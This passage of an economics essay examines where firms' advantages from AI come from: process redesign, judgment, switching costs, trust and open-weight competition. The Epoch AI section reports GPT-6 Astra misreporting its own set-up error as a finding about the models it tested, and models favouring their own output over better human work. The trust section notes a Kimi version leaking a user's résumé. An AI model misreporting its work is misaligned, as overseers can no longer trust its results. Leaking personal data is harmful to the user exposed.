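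AI also creates links between the steps of production. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps that a person can do by hand, do with AI's help, or leave to AI in an unbroken "chain". In this model, the usual rule of giving each step to whoever does it relatively best can fail.

Suppose a contract check has three steps. AI does the first and third well, but a person needs five minutes to check each. The second step takes a person eight minutes. AI gets it wrong 30% of the time, and a mistake takes 12 minutes to fix, so leaving that step to AI costs

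5 + 0.3 × 12 = 8.6 minutes

The job takes 8.6 minutes if AI does all three steps and a person checks only the finished result. It takes 5 + 8 + 5 = 18 minutes if the person keeps the second step, which is the better choice when that step is judged alone. A rival that compares AI with its staff one step at a time would never find the faster arrangement.

Much of a good process is also tacit, meaning that people know how to do it but have never written it down. The paralegal may have learned that one client's "standard terms" change every quarter. A competitor would not learn this from the firm's workflow chart.

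### Costs that come before the gains

Rearranging work is expensive, and firms pay for it before they see the benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe how this affects economic statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a broadly useful technology spend heavily on new processes, training, and trial and error. Accountants and statisticians mostly record this spending as an ordinary cost, although it produces something of lasting value. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and then grows too fast, tracing a J.

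Suppose a law firm has 20 lawyers who each bring in $300,000 a year, and two of them spend one year doing nothing but redesigning the firm's work.

| | Before | Year of change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | $6.0 million | $5.4 million | $6.9 million |
| New process, valued at what it cost | none | $0.6 million | none |
| Measured output per lawyer | $300,000 | $270,000 | $345,000 |
| Output per lawyer, counting the new process | $300,000 | $300,000 | $345,000 |

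Output per lawyer held steady and then rose by 15%, and part of that rise is a return on the earlier spending. The official figures would show a fall of 10% and then a rise of 28%.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if such hidden investment in computer hardware and software were counted. They inferred the hidden investment partly from share prices, so mispriced shares would distort the estimate.

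American factories have gone through a similar dip with AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 that using AI in production lowered productivity and profit in the short run, before longer-term gains. Factories also built up more half-finished goods, as one would expect if some stations on a line sped up and the next ones didn't. Older businesses suffered most of the losses. Firms that were pursuing growth or could learn from their other sites lost less.

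Those manufacturers were installing industrial systems, often alongside robots, before ChatGPT came out. A law firm has much less to rebuild, so its dip should be shallower.

The dip may protect the firm that changes first, because competitors have little reason to imitate a firm whose fees have dropped by a tenth during the year of change. If they wait for the good results and then need a year of their own to change, they will be about two years behind. However, the firm's partners see the same bad year, and some will want to give up.

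### Start-ups taught where to apply AI

Young firms have fewer existing processes to rearrange, which makes it easier to test whether process matters. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports a field experiment with 515 start-ups. It studies what they call the mapping problem, which is finding out where and how AI creates value in a firm's production.

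The start-ups had joined a global online training programme run by the business school INSEAD. Their median team had four people, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. A computer assigned firms at random within groups that shared a continent, a level of progress and a level of AI use, according to the trial's public registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025). This put 255 start-ups in the treated group and 260 in the control group.

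Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that every start-up got about $25,000 in credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, and three hours of technical training a week. The groups differed only in what they studied in a weekly 60-minute workshop. Control firms covered ordinary start-up topics, such as defining their customers, while treated firms studied companies that had reorganised around AI. At Gamma, for example, a single product manager could keep releasing features without an engineering team, and FazeShift had automated all eight steps of collecting payment from customers.

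| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 2.7 more (44%) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Had launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Had paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) more likely |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside investment they wanted | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 |
| Demand for labour | no change |

Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts. The treated firms' extra uses were mostly in building products and setting strategy. One start-up in the study replaced its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a sequence of AI modules, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

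The revenue result is the most striking but the least secure. Kim and colleagues had registered revenue as a secondary outcome, behind the number of AI uses and an index of progress. The gains were largest at and above the 90th percentile, so a fairly small number of firms accounted for much of the average gain. For example, suppose that ten of 100 control firms earn $10,000 each and the rest earn nothing, for an average of $1,000. If nine of 100 treated firms earn $10,000 each, one earns $100,000 and the rest earn nothing, the treated average is $1,900, although only one firm did better. The actual effect was broader than in this example, because more of the treated firms won customers. But only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue when the programme began, so the typical firm may have earned little or nothing in either group.

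Buteau also cites an estimate that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26%. This restates the main finding, because 1.26^2.7 is about 1.9. The estimate is valid only if the workshops raised revenue solely by adding uses, but they may also have made founders more ambitious or better at selling.

The experiment lasted about ten weeks and relied partly on founders' own reports. The registration lists another primary outcome, whether each start-up is still operating six months after the programme, but the paper appeared before then.

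Even with these doubts, the experiment is good evidence that firms with identical tools can get different results, but weaker evidence that the difference lasts. An hour a week of other companies' examples was enough to create the gap, and any competitor could study the same examples. A four-person team can then reorganise in a weekend, but the same lesson would probably take years to have an effect at a bank, which would need to rewrite job descriptions, change approval rules and persuade managers to run smaller departments.

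Some firms avoid the problem by organising around AI from the start. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) found that such start-ups have hierarchies half a seniority level flatter than others, with similar valuations. Valuations reflect investors' hopes, so this is not yet proof of better performance. The paper also found that these firms did more with fewer people mainly by building AI into the product, beyond giving AI tools to staff. A competitor's customers can see a product, so this kind of advantage is easier to notice.

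A firm may keep a process advantage for a long time if its rivals know how to copy it but their managers dislike delegating. Buteau, in *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, summarises Innessa Colaiacovo and Koning's study of 199 start-up founders. Whether founders adopted AI depended as much on their willingness to hand over work as on how capable they believed AI to be.

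### How process advantages leak

Consultants sell one client's lessons to the next, and this can work well. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants, which raised productivity by 17% in the first year. When the team returned nine years after the experiment for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), the plants had dropped about half of the new practices, often because a manager had left. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same company, but few had spread to other companies.

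A firm can buy a better process, but it has to keep working at it, and neighbouring firms won't pick it up by watching. This helps a firm with a process advantage keep it, unless its rivals hire the same consultants.

Software vendors spread process more easily, because an application comes with a way of working. AI agents have made this easier still. Many agents follow "skills", plain text files that tell them how to carry out a task. Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI products, packages the practices of leading AI teams as files that a customer's coding agent can read. The newsletter *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations* describes an agent called Hermes that can save a procedure as a new skill when it finishes a long task or fixes an error. Users of OpenClaw, a competing agent, share a large library of skills.

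This weakens one of the main protections. Suppose the paralegal's routine for checking supplier contracts is only in her head. A rival could get it only by hiring her or rediscovering it. Once an agent has worked beside her for a month, much of the routine may be in a file that anyone with access can copy in seconds. A rival with the file would still have to adopt the fixed fee and get its own partners to let paralegals make decisions.

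Staff who change jobs take with them the parts of a firm's process that nobody wrote down. In *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* (2014), Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt used an online résumé database to follow technology workers between American firms. They estimated that hiring people from companies that had invested in computing added 20% to 30% as much to productivity growth as a firm's own computing investment did. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) identifies flat and lean firms as the main drivers of this kind of spread in AI. That makes sense, because an employee of a ten-person company sees how the whole operation works, while a specialist in a large one may know only a single step.

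A single associate who left the second law firm would probably pass on the idea but not the working system, while the partner who designed the system could pass on both.

### What cheaper prediction does to judgment

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb gave the standard argument for the value of judgment in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They treat AI as a technology for prediction, which means using available information to fill in missing information. A weather forecast predicts rain, but deciding whether to carry an umbrella also takes judgment about how much one minds getting wet.

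Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect AI to make prediction cheaper, which should reduce the value of people who predict for a living. It should also raise the value of things used with prediction, including judgment about what to do with it. In the same way, when the price of coffee falls, people drink more of it and buy more sugar.

The argument is right in some cases and wrong in others, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that one contract in ten contains a clause that will cause trouble, and that negotiating the clause away costs $2,000. The trouble would cost half of the clients $15,000 each and the other half $500 each. A lawyer with judgment knows which kind of client she has, while a lawyer without it assumes the average loss.

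Without a prediction, even the vulnerable client faces an expected loss of only $1,500, so both lawyers let every contract through. With a perfect prediction, the lawyer without judgment removes every bad clause, while the one with judgment leaves the clause in for clients who would lose only $500. The table gives the average cost per contract, both in this case and when vulnerable clients would lose $30,000.

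| | Without judgment | With judgment | What judgment is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 loss, no prediction | $775 | $775 | $0 |
| $15,000 loss, perfect prediction | $200 | $125 | $75 |
| $30,000 loss, no prediction | $1,525 | $1,025 | $500 |
| $30,000 loss, perfect prediction | $200 | $125 | $75 |

In the first case, prediction makes judgment valuable because the lawyer can finally act on what she knows. In the second, it makes judgment much less valuable. Clients' only protection used to be a lawyer who knew which of them were vulnerable, and now the software catches the bad clauses anyway. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concluded similarly in a 2019 article on prediction and judgment that better prediction raises the returns to some kinds of judgment and lowers the returns to others. Popular versions of their argument usually leave out the lower returns.

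They also define judgment as what people use when nobody has been able to write down the objective. If a lawyer records that a certain kind of client would lose $15,000, the software can apply that figure without her.

### When the same assistant helps some and hurts others

If judgment matters, people with more of it should get more out of the same AI. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested this on small businesses in Kenya. They randomly chose some of 640 entrepreneurs to receive a GPT-4 business assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs who were already doing well improved by just over 15%, and those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

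Strong and weak performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. An assistant might offer a shopkeeper ten ideas, of which two suit the shop and one, such as a deep price cut, would ruin it. How much the advice helps then depends on how well the shopkeeper chooses. A difference between two parts of a sample is weaker evidence than an effect on the whole group, but the gap here is large and the explanation fits what the two groups did.

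Many other experiments have found the reverse. In the study of 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 raised the scores of below-average consultants by 43% and those of above-average ones by 17% on a task that the researchers had set and GPT-4 was good at. The same study included a business problem chosen because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, and consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, presents this problem as a test of knowing when to trust AI. AI seems to narrow the gap between workers when someone else has chosen a suitable task, and may widen it when workers have to judge for themselves where to use it.

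Being good at a job differs from being good at doing it with a machine. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 chess players through 3,281 tournaments of three kinds. In conventional chess, people play alone. In centaur chess, both players may consult a chess engine, a program that finds strong moves. In engine chess, people choose and tune the programs, which then play by themselves. For each skill, the table compares a typical player with one who is a standard deviation better.

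| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in a draw | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Better at ordinary chess | 22 points more likely to win | almost no effect | no detectable effect |
| Better at chess with engines | not applicable | 7.6 points more likely to win | 8.4 points less likely to lose |

Skill at ordinary chess, which takes years to acquire, almost entirely stopped mattering once everyone could use an engine. Having a stronger engine did not help either. New skills mattered instead, and the best human players were no more likely than others to have them. In engine chess they may even have been less likely to, though that result is borderline and rests on only 84 games.

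Chess engines gave nobody a lasting lead. DeepMind's AlphaZero used neural networks to beat Stockfish, the leading free engine, in laboratory tests, and an open-source version of the idea was playing in tournaments within months. Good commercial engines cost about $60. The skill of using engines was much harder to copy. Krakowski and colleagues could not find any written account of how players add value in engine tournaments, and the players had good reason to keep their settings secret.

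Krakowski and colleagues measured this new skill by past results in the same kind of tournament, which is nearly circular, so they also counted how many different engines each player had tried. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, and the data stop in 2017. Engines have become much stronger since then, and with 77% of engine games already ending in draws, people may have had less and less room to add anything.

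An associate who has tried six AI tools and knows where each one fails may run a law firm's AI system better than the firm's best contract lawyers, so putting those lawyers in charge by default could be an expensive mistake.

### Whether models are acquiring judgment

The argument so far depends on people having judgment that models lack. If models acquire it, firms can rent judgment as easily as they rent prediction, and it will spread in the same way. AI research is a good place to check whether models are acquiring it, because choosing the right experiment takes judgment, which researchers call taste.

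*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of judgment. A model receives a fixed research problem, designs an experiment, interprets the result and designs the next one. A separate coding agent does the programming, so the model's coding skill doesn't affect the outcome. The benchmark has eight tasks, each limited to 40 hours on an H100 (a widely used AI chip) or 120 hours in all. Twenty-four human experts tried the tasks under the same scheme, and the best human attempt on each became the standard.

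Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores at about a thirtieth of the cost of the average human attempt. The experts used 2.3 times as much computing to reach those scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so Opus 5.5 was fairly clearly more efficient, though by how much is uncertain. Models' efficiency at reaching good results has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Progress measured by the final score has not sped up, and still doubles about every 14.6 months.

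Epoch AI got less impressive results when it tested models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily business, as Mantell and Stewart describe, and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment.

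In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who saw that many blank answers would probably have checked the set-up first. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's charts to follow but still produced an overcrowded one.

The November trial used newer models, but none met the employee standard on any task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models on research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness when they have to judge which output to trust. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly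 tie on Epoch AI's general index. A firm that used that index to choose between them would have missed most of the difference.

Anthropic tested a third kind of judgment in August 2026 with a benchmark called TASTE, in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with them about 77% of the time. TASTE has only 92 pairs, so the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points either way, and Fable 5 may have done barely better than guessing.

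These results are consistent if one separates choosing a goal from pursuing it. TasteVal sets the problem and scores the answer, so a model can use the score to check whether an experiment helped. Sherburn's own definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, which the benchmark leaves out. Epoch AI's tasks and TASTE both require a model to decide what is interesting or important, without a score to check that decision against. Judgment about how to reach a given goal is therefore spreading quickly, and faster than judgment about which goals to pursue. Private data may matter here too, because a firm's record of which findings its clients cared about is the sort of score that Epoch AI's tasks lacked.

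The boundary between what models can do and what needs a person is moving. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% still means a failed task, since a person has to find and fix every mistake. A model that improves from 65% to 95% may therefore save its user little work, while the last five points remove the need for a person. An advantage that rests on judgment could look safe for years and then disappear with one model release.

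For the second law firm, ranking flagged clauses against a written list of what a client cares about is a task with a clear goal, so a model will probably soon do it as well as an associate. Writing the list requires talking with the client, who may not know what matters to them until someone asks the right question.

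## Distribution, switching costs and trust

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away only one part of what most customers buy. Taboga points out that they pay for a service. The service also includes the software that prompts the model and handles its failures, the tools the model can use, a supply of up-to-date information, the computers that run it, and promises about security, uptime and support. A competitor that downloads the weights still has to build or buy the rest. It then has to reach customers, persuade them to leave their current supplier, and convince them that their documents will be safe.

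### Reaching customers

Suppose Marlow has five salespeople who each sign up two law firms a month, so a six-month lead brings in 60 firms. Then the company that sells word-processing software to 10,000 law firms adds contract review to its menus. If one firm in twenty tries the feature in the first month, that is 500 firms. Marlow's salespeople would need more than four years to sign up that many.

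The larger company can compete without a better product because its customers' security teams approved the company years ago and its feature is the default, the option people get if they do nothing. Many people never look for another. In the Bing experiment, making the search results visibly worse drove few users away, so people will probably keep using a default even when a rival is better.

A supplier also needs enough computers to serve the customers it attracts. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and paused new subscriptions three days later. It said in a statement that 48 hours of demand had pushed it close to its limits, and that it would put existing subscribers first and reopen places in batches (ABC News, *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity*, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought Moonshot had not foreseen the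 surge and lacked the chips for it. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, so Moonshot had been turning customers away during the short period when its model was most attractive.

### The cost of leaving

Suppose a law firm would have to spend $30,000 to retrain staff, set up new connections and re-enter its negotiating positions if it left Marlow, and it expects to keep its next product for three years. A rival with an equally good product would have to charge $10,000 a year less to win the firm over, so Marlow can charge almost that much more.

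Sellers can compete this advantage away. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarises the standard theory, in which sellers "invest then harvest" by charging little to win customers and raising the price once leaving is expensive. If two vendors know that a new law firm will eventually pay an extra $30,000, each will offer up to $30,000 in discounts to get it, and the winner ends up no better off. But Marlow did not need to offer discounts to the 60 firms it signed while no other vendor had the capability. If it can charge each of them an extra $10,000 a year, it will bring in an extra $600,000 a year after its technical lead has gone.

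Switching costs do least to keep a model provider's heaviest users, because the cost of moving is mostly fixed while the savings grow with use. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek's. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. A $30,000 migration would be a small expense for a company saving that much.

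Companies also add suppliers without leaving the old ones. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of corporate teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had. Yet OpenAI's share of corporate spending on models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. If a company keeps paying OpenAI $1 million a year and starts paying Anthropic the same amount, OpenAI's share of its spending halves even though the company has not switched.

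These corporate figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Neutral figures are scarce. The Azure records that Demirer and colleagues studied show what companies bought, but they stop in June 2025 and cover only one seller, which has its own interest in keeping customers.

### How agents and standards change the cost

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Connecting five AI assistants to eight of a law firm's systems takes 40 separate connections without a common standard but only 13 with one, because each assistant and each system needs to be connected just once. If the firm replaces an assistant, it can keep the eight connections for its own systems.

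Even with MCP, switching suppliers takes some work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that logging in, choosing a model and the user interface still differ between suppliers. Taboga counts a company's MCP set-up itself as a switching cost, because someone has to configure the passwords and decide which files the assistant may open.

Agents may lower switching costs by doing the work of moving. A coding agent can rewrite Marlow's instructions for a new model, run them on a set of test contracts, and fix what fails. Many developers have also built their software so that little has to be moved. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, describes how OpenRouter lets them name fallback models for specified circumstances. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites a program that cut costs by 85% on one benchmark and 45% on another by dividing requests between cheap and expensive models. A company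 that already divides its work among several models can drop one without much trouble.

Saved context works in the opposite direction. A provider can keep a processed copy, called a cache, of text a customer recently sent, and charge much less when the same text comes again. Agents depend on this because they resend their instructions, files and earlier results at every step. In October 2026 the average agent request on OpenRouter carried about 86,200 tokens, versus 3,500 for a person's request, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the marketplace's annual study.

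*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tests what happens when a customer moves such a history. The researchers sent the same text to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and to a Qwen model that did not.

| Length of history | Cost of moving, compared with staying | New provider's price compared with the old one's, with no cache at either |
|---|---|---|
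| 10,000 tokens | 13 times as much | 47% lower |
| 100,000 tokens | 25 times as much | 44% lower |
| 200,000 tokens | 26 times as much | 44% lower |

The last column shows that the new provider was the cheaper of the two. A customer who switches loses only the discount on text that the old provider has saved. An agent halfway through a long comparison of contracts should therefore usually finish with the provider it started with. The next contract has no saved text with any provider, so Marlow can send it to whichever is cheapest.

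Long-term memory ties customers more firmly to a supplier. If an assistant has spent a year recording how each partner at a law firm likes clauses worded, and the supplier stores those notes in its own format, the firm can't easily move them to another product. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* concludes that switching can become harder even while the price of tokens falls. A cautious firm could keep such notes in plain text on its own machines.

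### Trust

A law firm that uploads its clients' contracts wants to know where the supplier stores them, who can read them, and who pays if they leak. Taboga observes that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need documented answers from a company they can hold liable. A firm that downloads a model's weights gets no such assurance.

If a leak would cost the law firm $5 million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, a supplier's promise to cover the loss is worth about $5,000 a year, but only if the supplier could actually pay. Marlow probably couldn't without insurance, so the same promise is worth more from Microsoft. Promises about uptime matter too, because a service that runs 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, compared with nearly 88 for one that runs 99% of the time.

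Chinese developers face further doubts about data security. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. Taboga also cites a 2026 case in which an earlier version of Kimi disclosed a user's résumé to an unrelated person. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July.

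However, a customer can trust the host of an open-weight model without trusting its developer. An American cloud company can run a Chinese model on its own machines, sign the usual contract, and send none of the customer's text to China. The customer still has to check the model for hidden risks. Trust therefore favours the company that runs the service, which may not be the one that trained the model. A rival can't earn a reputation like a large cloud company's in a few months, but Marlow can benefit from some of that reputation by hosting its product there.

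### Two Chinese releases and the stock market

If distribution and trust protect a firm, its shares should fall less when a strong new rival appears. Taboga compared share price movements around the releases of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. The DeepSeek-R1 window runs from 24 to 27 January 2025, a few days after the release, because investors reacted only once usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. The Kimi K3 window runs from 15 to 17 July 2026. Zhipu AI is the listed company behind Z.ai and its GLM models.

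| | Around DeepSeek-R1 | Around Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not yet listed | −35.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 came with a claim that training had been very cheap, so investors worried about future demand for chips. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 like a frontier model and made no such claim. Taboga interprets the July fall in share prices as a reaction to one more credible supplier at the existing price, which mainly hurts firms that sell models and little else. Zhipu and MiniMax fit that description. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also train good models, but they can earn money from those models through their other products and many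 existing customers. Alphabet fits this interpretation less well, since its shares fell by more than Nvidia's.

Taboga warns against reading these figures as effects of the releases. Both windows were in earnings season, and the July window also overlapped with a wider decline in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. This other news could have added to the falls or offset them, so the releases' effects could be smaller or larger than the falls.

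Zhipu also had other problems. 张 (2026), in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* (roughly, "Zhipu plunges, and Kimi was only the trigger"), reports that its early shareholders became free to sell on 8 July and that the company completed a sale of about HK$31 billion in new shares on 13 July. The share price had climbed from HK$1,097 in mid-June to a peak of HK$2,980 after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Taboga's figure implies that it had dropped to about HK$1,700 by 15 July, more than 40% below the peak, before the window opened.

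Some of the 35% fall also came too early to be a reaction to the release. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) reports that Zhipu's shares fell 28.5% on 17 July, so they lost about 9% the day before. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the early hours of the 17th, Chinese time, after trading on the 16th had ended.

The large companies' small losses are also hard to interpret because these companies have many other businesses. If AI models made up a tenth of a company's value and that tenth lost 35%, the shares would fall by only 3.5%, even if nothing protected the AI business.

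Still, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell sharply again when Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, according to IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026). Two such falls make coincidence less likely, and investors seem to believe that a lab without other assets is easy to replace.

### Paying six times the price

What customers pay is better evidence than what investors expect. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter's daily data from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens and earned about 96% of revenue. They cost around six times as much per token as open ones, whose scores on graduate-level science questions were about 90% as high. (The average prices Nagle and Yue give for that summer, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, differ by a factor of eight.)

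Often the cheaper model was also the better one by these measures. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on the science questions against 67% for GPT-4.1, and it cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue simulated moving customers off every closed model that an open one beat on both score and price. In the simulation, the average price fell by about 70%, which would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025 when applied to an estimated $35.1 billion market.

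The simulated saving is probably too high. The simulation assumes that the open model would need the same number of tokens for the same work, and Kimi K3's running costs show how wrong that assumption can be. The simulation also assumes that the whole market resembles OpenRouter, which had about 1% of it.

Taboga takes the premium as a sign that users will pay for reliability and to avoid the cost of moving. Switching is so easy on OpenRouter, though, that rebuilding connections can't explain much of the premium. Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons, which they could not separate:

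- instructions that developers have tuned to one model's habits
- qualities that benchmarks miss, such as safety or style
- legal recourse against an established company
- caution about unfamiliar brands
- plain ignorance of the alternatives
- the mistaken belief that using an open model exposes a firm's data to others

They also found that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. Those customers probably weren't paying attention, since the savings didn't require giving up closed models.

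The premium did not hold open models back for long. Taboga's estimates for OpenRouter cover closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens | The four American labs' tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

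In the six months to July 2026, the four labs' volume almost tripled, but everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold. At the start of that period, *State of AI* found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, which suggested that cheap models would not gain much. But it compared models at one moment, which was a poor guide to what customers would do as the cheap models improved.

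Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter also grew, from under 10% to 63% in the year to July 2026, according to an estimate cited in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). However, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that although Chinese models led for the thirtieth week running in late November, their volume fell 6.7% that week while the total rose 8.2%.

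Token counts overstate how much business has moved to open-weight models. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens on OpenRouter in November 2026 but only 54% of spending, because much of the text they send is repeated. Open-weight models' share of spending rose from about 4% in mid-2025 to just over a quarter that November, but most spending still went to closed models.

### What one marketplace leaves out

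Nagle and Yue argued that OpenRouter's unusual customers strengthened their result, because if even customers who want the option to switch stayed with closed models, others would be more likely to. By the same reasoning, the later move to open models was probably smaller outside OpenRouter. OpenRouter also has a financial interest in what its data show, since it earns a fee when customers use many models instead of buying directly from one lab. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) reports that Stripe, OpenRouter's new owner, published the annual study.

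The rest of the market is much harder to measure. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls every measure of open-model use "incredibly imprecise". Amazon and Microsoft probably host a great deal of it on their clouds, but he has not seen them break down their usage by type of model. Nobody counts the models that companies run on their own machines. Marlow would learn more by asking its customers which AI suppliers they have approved and how long approval took.

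### The open-source precedent

Open-source software, which began to spread in the early 1990s, offers a longer record. Software companies feared that nobody would pay for what they could get free, but thirty years later open and closed software are both profitable. Taboga gives several reasons. Free code mostly suited organisations with engineers who could inspect and change it, while other buyers wanted a finished system and someone to call when it failed. Sellers of closed software moved into related services, such as managed databases and security. Free web servers helped the commercial internet grow, which created demand for paid products. Some of the threatened companies also adopted free programs. Microsoft now supports Linux, a free operating system, on its cloud, and Oracle owns MySQL, a free competitor to its own database.

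Demand for chips has kept growing since DeepSeek-R1's release, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have also released open-weight models.

The history is less comforting for firms whose main product became free. Oracle got MySQL by buying Sun Microsystems, whose expensive servers had lost much of their market to cheap machines running Linux. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle survived, but they already had large customer bases when free software arrived. Taboga accepts that open source moved profits to other parts of the industry and did not preserve them for the companies it displaced.

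A copy of Linux runs on a computer the user already owns, while a large AI model needs expensive chips for every answer, so the owners of data centres should do better this time. Closed developers also have an advantage that sellers of operating systems lacked. Because a much better model appears every couple of months, they can keep charging for whatever the free models can't yet do.

That advantage matters less for work that better models can improve only up to a point, such as contract review. Lambert observes that many companies set up an open model once, find it good enough, and never replace it. A law firm could treat a contract checker the same way, and the model's developer might earn nothing from it. Somebody would still have to install the checker, connect it to the firm's files, and provide support. Red Hat built a business on doing this for Linux, and IBM paid $34 billion for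 the company in 2019. Marlow could try the same with an open-weight model, but it would be competing with every other company that can install one, and the law firm's existing software supplier would already have a relationship with the firm.
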